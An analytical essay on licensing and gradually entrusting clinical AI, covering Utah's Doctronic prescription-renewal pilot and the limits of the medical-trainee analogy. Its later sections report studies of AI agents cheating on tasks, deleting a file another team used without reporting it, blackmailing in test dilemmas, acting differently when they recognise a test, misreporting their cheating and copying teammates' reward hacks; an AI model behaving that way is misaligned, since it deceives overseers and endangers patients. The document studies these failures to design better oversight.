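Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel endorsed licensing in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, published in April 2026. Bergman described to Penn LDI how it might work at a rural health centre that has lost most of its doctors. An AI model would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination and on any relevant specialty examination. It would then treat a set number of patients at the centre while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well enough, it would receive a one- or two-year licence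 for a defined scope in that setting, perhaps to take histories and recommend next steps but not to prescribe alone. Bergman and colleagues want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, paid for by developers' fees, to certify systems nationally.

Bergman argues that AI which only makes doctors more productive cannot close a shortfall of tens of thousands of physicians, because the number of doctors still limits how many patients can be treated, and that only AI that handles some care with little or no supervision would add capacity. This is a serious argument for reducing supervision at some point, but it does not show that a given system is ready. The shortage also makes readiness harder to establish, because a centre with hardly any doctors can review few of the AI's cases, and a good record at a well-staffed teaching hospital may not carry over.

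Both proposals draw on a doctor's whole career, from examinations and residency to licensing, hospital privileges and discipline. The list of permitted functions is the closest equivalent to an EPA, especially once a local committee has decided which functions to allow. The examinations are furthest from the EPA model because a score describes the system rather than a task, much as a competency describes a trainee. The supervised period makes up for this only if clinicians review the same functions that the licence will cover.

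### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that regulates the field agrees. Doctronic, which offers an AI health assistant, obtained such an agreement for renewing prescriptions and launched the service in January 2026.

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the prescription with electronic records, then asks the patient about the medicine's effectiveness, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

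The signed terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which kept the word "draft" in its title after the parties signed it in October 2025. They set three phases:

| Phase | Cases | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
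| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, after the renewal has gone |
| 3 | Later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

Press accounts describe the phases differently. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* gives the first threshold as 250 renewals in each drug class. The state has since changed the count, which probably explains some of the differences. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group, and the office must still approve the move to phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check on 10 percent of cases, but the signed agreement requires physicians to review every case.

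The new count brings the pilot closer to EPAs. The approved list has about 190 medicines, including vitamin D and the blood thinner apixaban, so the original 250 patients might have provided only one or two renewals of some drugs and none of others. Successful vitamin D renewals are little evidence that the system can recognise a patient who should stop taking apixaban. Dividing the work by type of medicine makes each permission narrower and the evidence for it more relevant. The state also removed butalbital (a sedative used in headache pills) and flecainide (which treats abnormal heart rhythms) from the list.

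The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. The system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician then considered the case. Either the first or the second physician accepted the recommendation in 97 percent of the cases where the system recommended renewal. The system passed the remaining 28 percent of requests to a physician, who found 69 percent of these escalations appropriate and the rest overly cautious.

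The 97 percent agreement rate is generous because only disputed renewals went to a second physician, who could raise the rate but never lower it. A fairer check would also send a sample of the undisputed renewals to a second physician. Even by the generous count, the system recommended about two renewals per 100 requests that neither physician accepted, and in phase two those would have gone straight to the pharmacy.

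Physicians disagree with each other too, though, so perfect agreement would be the wrong standard. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed among themselves. Most of the disagreements also seem to have posed little danger. The three-month status report in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rated the cases reported by then between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", and said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident.

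A bigger reservation is that Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. They work for a company that wants the system to advance, and they are as tempted as any other reviewer to stop checking. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, had noted the lack of plans for an independent evaluation, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Utah has since started one.

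The company and the state also talk about excessive caution differently. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The state, in a data sheet quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. The state's attitude seems wiser at this stage, since an unnecessary referral takes some of a doctor's time, while a missed one may harm a patient.

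### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on April 20 to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The signers had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust doses and look for side effects and interactions. Patients who keep renewing without this reassessment may stay on unsuitable treatment for years.

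The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that the board's role was advisory, and that a physician was still approving every renewal. They invited the board to examine the data and future proposals, and the two sides later set up a working group.

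The state's reply is convincing about phase one, when the arrangement is close to ordinary care. But the board's argument is strongest against phases two and three, when a patient may receive the medicine before any physician has looked at the case. The American College of Physicians made the same distinction, adding that agreement between the system and its reviewers does not by itself show that the system can safely work independently.

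The dispute is partly about what to compare the system with. The board describes a renewal as an occasion for clinical judgement. Doctronic says in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, a system that asks every patient about side effects might improve on common practice and still fall short of the care the board describes. To settle this, the state would need to count errors in ordinary renewals as well as in Doctronic's.

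### What 250 cases can establish

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals in one group of medicines and find no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the probability of such a clean run is

(1 − p)^250.

If the true rate of serious errors is 1 percent, the system still has about an 8 percent chance of completing 250 renewals without one. That chance falls to 5 percent at a true rate of about 1.2 percent, so a clean run of 250 is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with any rate up to that level. At 1.2 percent, 10,000 renewals would include about 120 serious errors.

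The calculation assumes that later patients resemble the first 250 and that the reviewers notice every serious error. If they noticed only 70 percent, the upper limit would be about 1.7 percent. In phase two, 1,000 clean cases would reduce the limit to about 0.3 percent, but physicians would find any errors after the prescription had reached the pharmacy. Showing a rate below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 clean cases. For many medicines on the list, 250 clean cases may be enough to start reviewing prescriptions after they reach the pharmacy, but they are weak support for reducing review to a small sample, particularly for drugs where a mistake could be fatal.

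The signed agreement also sets no pass marks for the measures it names in each phase, including the rate of agreement with physicians. It sets no error rate that would return the system to phase one, although the state may end the pilot at any time. The Utah Department of Commerce has since set pass marks for Legion Health, whose system renews psychiatric medicines. It requires more than 98 percent agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent on the next 1,000. Doctronic's rates of 91 and 97 percent would both fall short, although the two systems handle different medicines and may count agreement differently. But if careful physicians disagree with each other more than 2 percent of the time, a system may reach pass marks this high only when its reviewers are not being careful.

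Nolla Health's pilot, which began in autumn 2026, covers first prescriptions for mild acne and deals with some of these problems. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports that two physicians independently review each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions. To advance, the system needs 95 percent agreement, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Even if none of the 100 patients had a serious event, the true rate could be up to 3 percent, but the treatments are creams and gels, so the likely harm is smaller.

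Doctronic was still in phase one when Fierce Healthcare reported its five-month results. Its agreement ran until October 2026, and the office had to decide whether to extend it. The state had meanwhile approved two more pilots, one for prescription renewals and one for pelvic floor therapy, but *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reported in October that neither had begun. Utah is also considering several long-term models. One of them, according to the slides for the medical board, is to license AI, with a "digital residency" under state monitoring.

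## Where the comparison between trainees and AI agents fails

A "digital residency" would treat an AI agent's supervised work as grounds for supervising it less, as a hospital does with a trainee. The inference depends on six assumptions that hold reasonably well for trainees:

1. Supervision improves the person supervised.
2. The person who receives the permission is the person the supervisors observed.
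3. Someone who succeeds on the observed cases will succeed on similar ones.
4. Someone who behaves well under supervision will behave well without it.
5. Someone answers for mistakes.
6. A mistake stays local.

All six are doubtful for AI agents, but the consequences for the medical model vary. In some cases, a hospital can keep the model and change the rule for promotion. In others, a reason for trusting trainees has no counterpart in software.

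### Learning from correction

Patil and colleagues' caveat that AI tools do not learn from a supervisor's corrections is too broad. Developers can retrain a model on corrected work, and Weber and Taneja want their agent to absorb a professional's methods.

How much a model learns depends on what the corrections contain. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The researchers tested an older model on fictional dilemmas in which it could reach its goal by misbehaving, such as by blackmailing someone. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

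This resembles the difference between a supervisor who only corrects a resident and one who explains the correction. But a general practice can't retrain a model on thousands of examples, so the nurse's corrections would probably become notes that the agent reads before writing the next message. The agent might then copy the mistakes described in those notes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, some of which could see their teammates' submissions. Most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". Agents may be less likely to copy honest mistakes than cheats, but a practice should test whether its file of corrections helps.

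If the agent doesn't learn, supervision measures its performance without improving it. An agent that needs corrections on 10 percent of its messages in March will probably need them on 10 percent in June, and more months of review will only make the estimate of that rate more precise. The practice should then either change the agent or keep requiring the nurse's approval.

The comparison still holds, but one argument for promoting trainees does not apply to a fixed agent. Unlike a trainee, the agent is not harmed by permanent supervision, so promoting it has to be justified by the benefit to patients and staff.

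### The same agent after an update

A supplier can replace the model inside a product overnight and keep the product's name. Patil and colleagues warn that performance may then get worse without notice. An agent that learns from corrections has a milder form of this problem, since each stored correction slightly alters the agent that the supervisors observed.

The FDA partly addresses this with "predetermined change control plans", which allow changes to AI-enabled medical software after authorisation. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) argues that these plans suit planned, limited changes better than unexpected shifts in the behaviour of general-purpose models. It also describes "silent failure", in which a system seems to work normally while becoming less useful. This can happen without an update, because the patients, the data or the clinic's routines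 have changed.

The best reply is an expiry rule like the one for the blood test messages, followed by new tests. Patil and colleagues recommend recording the date, model, settings and prompt templates for each use, repeating local validation, and revising or retiring the use if the model's behaviour changes. Software has an advantage here because the invented practice could run its 1,500 past results through a new version before that version contacted any patient, while a hospital can't send a resident back through the same patients.

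Old cases may not reveal new faults, though, so the practice would still need a period of supervised live work. Supervising 1,000 messages at 200 a week would take five weeks. If the supplier updated the model every two months, the nurse would be approving messages for more than half of the period between updates. The practice might do better to insist on a version that doesn't change.

Permission has to apply to a particular version and set-up of an agent. But the comparison fails if a supplier changes the model without telling its customers, because nobody then knows which agent the record describes.

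### From observed cases to new ones

Supervisors can generalise from a few observations because human skills tend to be correlated. A surgeon who can manage a difficult cataract can usually manage a routine one. AI models' abilities are less closely correlated, and a model may solve very hard problems but fail at trivial ones.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Yet all five could solve at least one question in every group of related questions when one success in several tries was enough. A supervisor who sees such a model succeed therefore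 knows it can do the task, but can't assume it will succeed next time.

A drop of this size is less mysterious than it looks. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right with probability

0.97^4 ≈ 0.89.

Kelly and colleagues also built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so it probably exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The test used single questions rather than the longer tasks that agents perform. Even so, the consistent score is more relevant to granting permission, because permission covers many future cases. A professor of medicine interviewed for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* had seen the problem in multi-agent systems. When asked repeatedly which clinical trials the same patient could join, the systems sometimes found four and sometimes none.

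*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes stability when a model repeats the same task from stability when irrelevant details change. A practice could test both by giving the agent each past blood result ten times, then changing the patient's name or the order of the tests. If the agent's decision to send the message also changes, its good record on the original cases is weak evidence that it is reliable.

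Good conduct in conversation may not carry over to tasks that involve tools either. Kutasov and colleagues think one cause of the misbehaviour they studied was that nearly all the relevant safety training had consisted of conversations in which the model used no tools. This training had worked for models that mostly chatted, but not for models that took actions. Training on dilemmas close to the test improved the test score without improving the results of separate audits. They call such training risky because it hides misconduct without removing much of it. A residency programme would have the same problem if it coached residents on the cases its assessors would use.

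Their better method was to train the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. It matched the best results on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did better on a broader assessment. So conduct can generalise, but a buyer can't tell from a test score which kind of training produced the score. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models trained identically on examples of good behaviour could adopt different values in new situations, depending on the documents used earlier in their training.

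*From Prediction to Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper, likewise argues that trust earned by making accurate diagnoses does not carry over to ordering tests or changing records.

These findings show that a handful of observations is not enough to entrust an agent with a task. Two recent satisfactory observations may be enough for a small task in a Utrecht clerkship, but they would show very little about an agent. Task-by-task entrustment is still compatible with the findings, which strengthen the case for defining each task narrowly, because an agent's success on one task is a poor guide to its success on neighbouring ones.

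### Conduct without an observer

Integrity is one reason to trust an AI system, and testers can measure part of it. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, shows how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

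Cheating rates vary widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8 percent, according to Faisal. The scenarios were designed to expose cheating, so these figures don't estimate how often an agent would cheat in a clinic. But they give buyers a reason to choose one model over another, and to worry if a supplier swaps models, even for one from the same company.

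It is harder to know for an agent than for a trainee whether a good test result predicts conduct in real use. A model may behave well because it recognises the test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in an example from the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. An agent's account of its own conduct is also weak evidence without the logs, unlike a resident's admission of a mistake. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that models did not consistently admit attempted cheating when asked, and described the attempts as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood what the rules allowed.

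Trainees behave differently when watched, too. The Malaysian pharmacy students who did well in an examination but badly with mystery shoppers may be an example, although the harsh scoring may explain part of the gap. Medical supervisors have never been able to assume that trainees will act the same way unsupervised, so they review night shifts and cross-check what trainees tell them.

The same remedy works for agents, but the practice should also hide from the agent whether a nurse will read a given message. If every message goes into the same queue, and the nurse reviews a random sample after promotion, the agent has no obvious cue that it is unobserved. Testing with real requests also helps, because a model may detect that an invented patient is too tidy.

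The comparison would fail for an agent that could reliably tell checked cases from unchecked ones and behaved differently in each. Its clean record, however long, would be evidence only of how it behaves in checked cases. A trainee could in principle behave this way too, but would have to keep up the deception for years among colleagues who talk to each other.

### Who answers for a mistake

A resident who starts to work unsupervised becomes responsible for that work, but an AI agent does not. If something goes wrong, the resident has to face the patient and may lose their licence.

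Clinicians expect to remain responsible for what an AI agent does. Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*. The physicians spoke mainly about being accountable for bad outcomes, and the nurses about having to notice a problem and step in. One nurse said that if the AI makes a mistake, "the patient isn't going to talk to the AI about it". Another worried about being unable to switch off after work because the system would keep running in the background. The participants were volunteers, mostly talking about systems they had not yet used, so the interviews are better evidence of what clinicians fear than of what will happen.

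*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* describes an "accountability vacuum" in the United States. Developers call their systems mere tools, the organisations that deploy them point to the vendors' promises, and clinicians remain liable. One interviewee said of surgeons who use AI tools that "at the end of the day, they are on the hook". Under malpractice law, a physician can be at fault for following a harmful AI recommendation or for ignoring a helpful one.

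Institutions can partly fill this gap by deciding in advance who is responsible. Patil and colleagues want a named owner for every educational activity that uses AI, and the licensing proposals would make developers more liable as their systems gained autonomy. These rules can ensure that an injured patient receives an explanation and compensation, but they cannot give the agent a resident's reasons to be careful, such as conscience and the fear of losing a career.

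The comparison fails outright because entrusting a trainee transfers responsibility to the trainee, and an AI agent cannot take responsibility. A hospital can still use supervision levels for agents, but a person has to answer for the work even at the highest level.

Mache and colleagues argue that people need the authority, competence and opportunity to intervene, and that a nominal "human in the loop" is not enough. In the invented practice, it would be unfair to hold the nurse responsible for messages she no longer sees. Whoever authorised the promotion should be responsible, and should be able to stop the agent and have paid time to check its work.

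### One error, many copies

A resident with a mistaken belief about thyroid tests can harm only their own patients, but an AI model with the same mistake may repeat it in every clinic that uses the model.

*Explain Your Code* (2026) describes a programming course in which an AI examiner questioned 247 students about their own code. No staff were in the room, and nobody reviewed the grades before the system recorded them. Students could appeal to teaching assistants, who read the transcript and the code. Of the 23 appeals, 13 came from one recurring error, which the staff then corrected for every affected student.

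A repeated error is easier to trace than scattered ones, and fixing it once can fix it everywhere. Human examiners make many errors, and theirs are scattered. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites research on a British clinical examination for doctors, in which differences in examiners' strictness alone changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25, and no single correction can put those results right.

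Someone has to notice a mistake before it can be corrected. Students have a reason to appeal grades that are unfairly low, but not grades that are too high. Patients who wrongly receive a reassuring message similarly have little reason to question it, and may not discover the mistake until they are seriously ill.

Copies also spread faults and produce evidence faster. Suppose 100 practices use the same agent and each sends 200 messages a week. A fault that affects one message in 1,000 would reach about 20 patients in the first week, while a single practice would see about one such message every five weeks. A single practice would also need 15 weeks to collect 3,000 messages without a serious error, enough to suggest that the rate of such errors is below 0.1 percent. Together, the 100 practices could collect them in about a day if they checked the messages and shared the results. The pooled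 record would still be weak evidence for a practice with unusual patients or a different laboratory.

A second AI model may not be an independent check on the first. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models' judgements with people's in published psychology experiments, found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to do well and badly on the same experiments, despite coming from different companies. If that pattern extends to clinical work, using one to review the other would catch fewer errors than their separate error rates suggest.

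The comparison still holds when an agent repeats errors, but the rule for granting permission has to change. A trainee's permission doesn't need to limit the number of patients because the working day already does, but an agent's permission should specify how many cases it may handle, across all sites, before someone reviews the results. For example, the agent could begin in three practices and expand to 30 only after a review.

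Cheating may also spread among agents that see each other's work. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Practices could reduce this risk by preventing their agents from reading one another's output, but the agents would then also miss any good corrections made by other agents.
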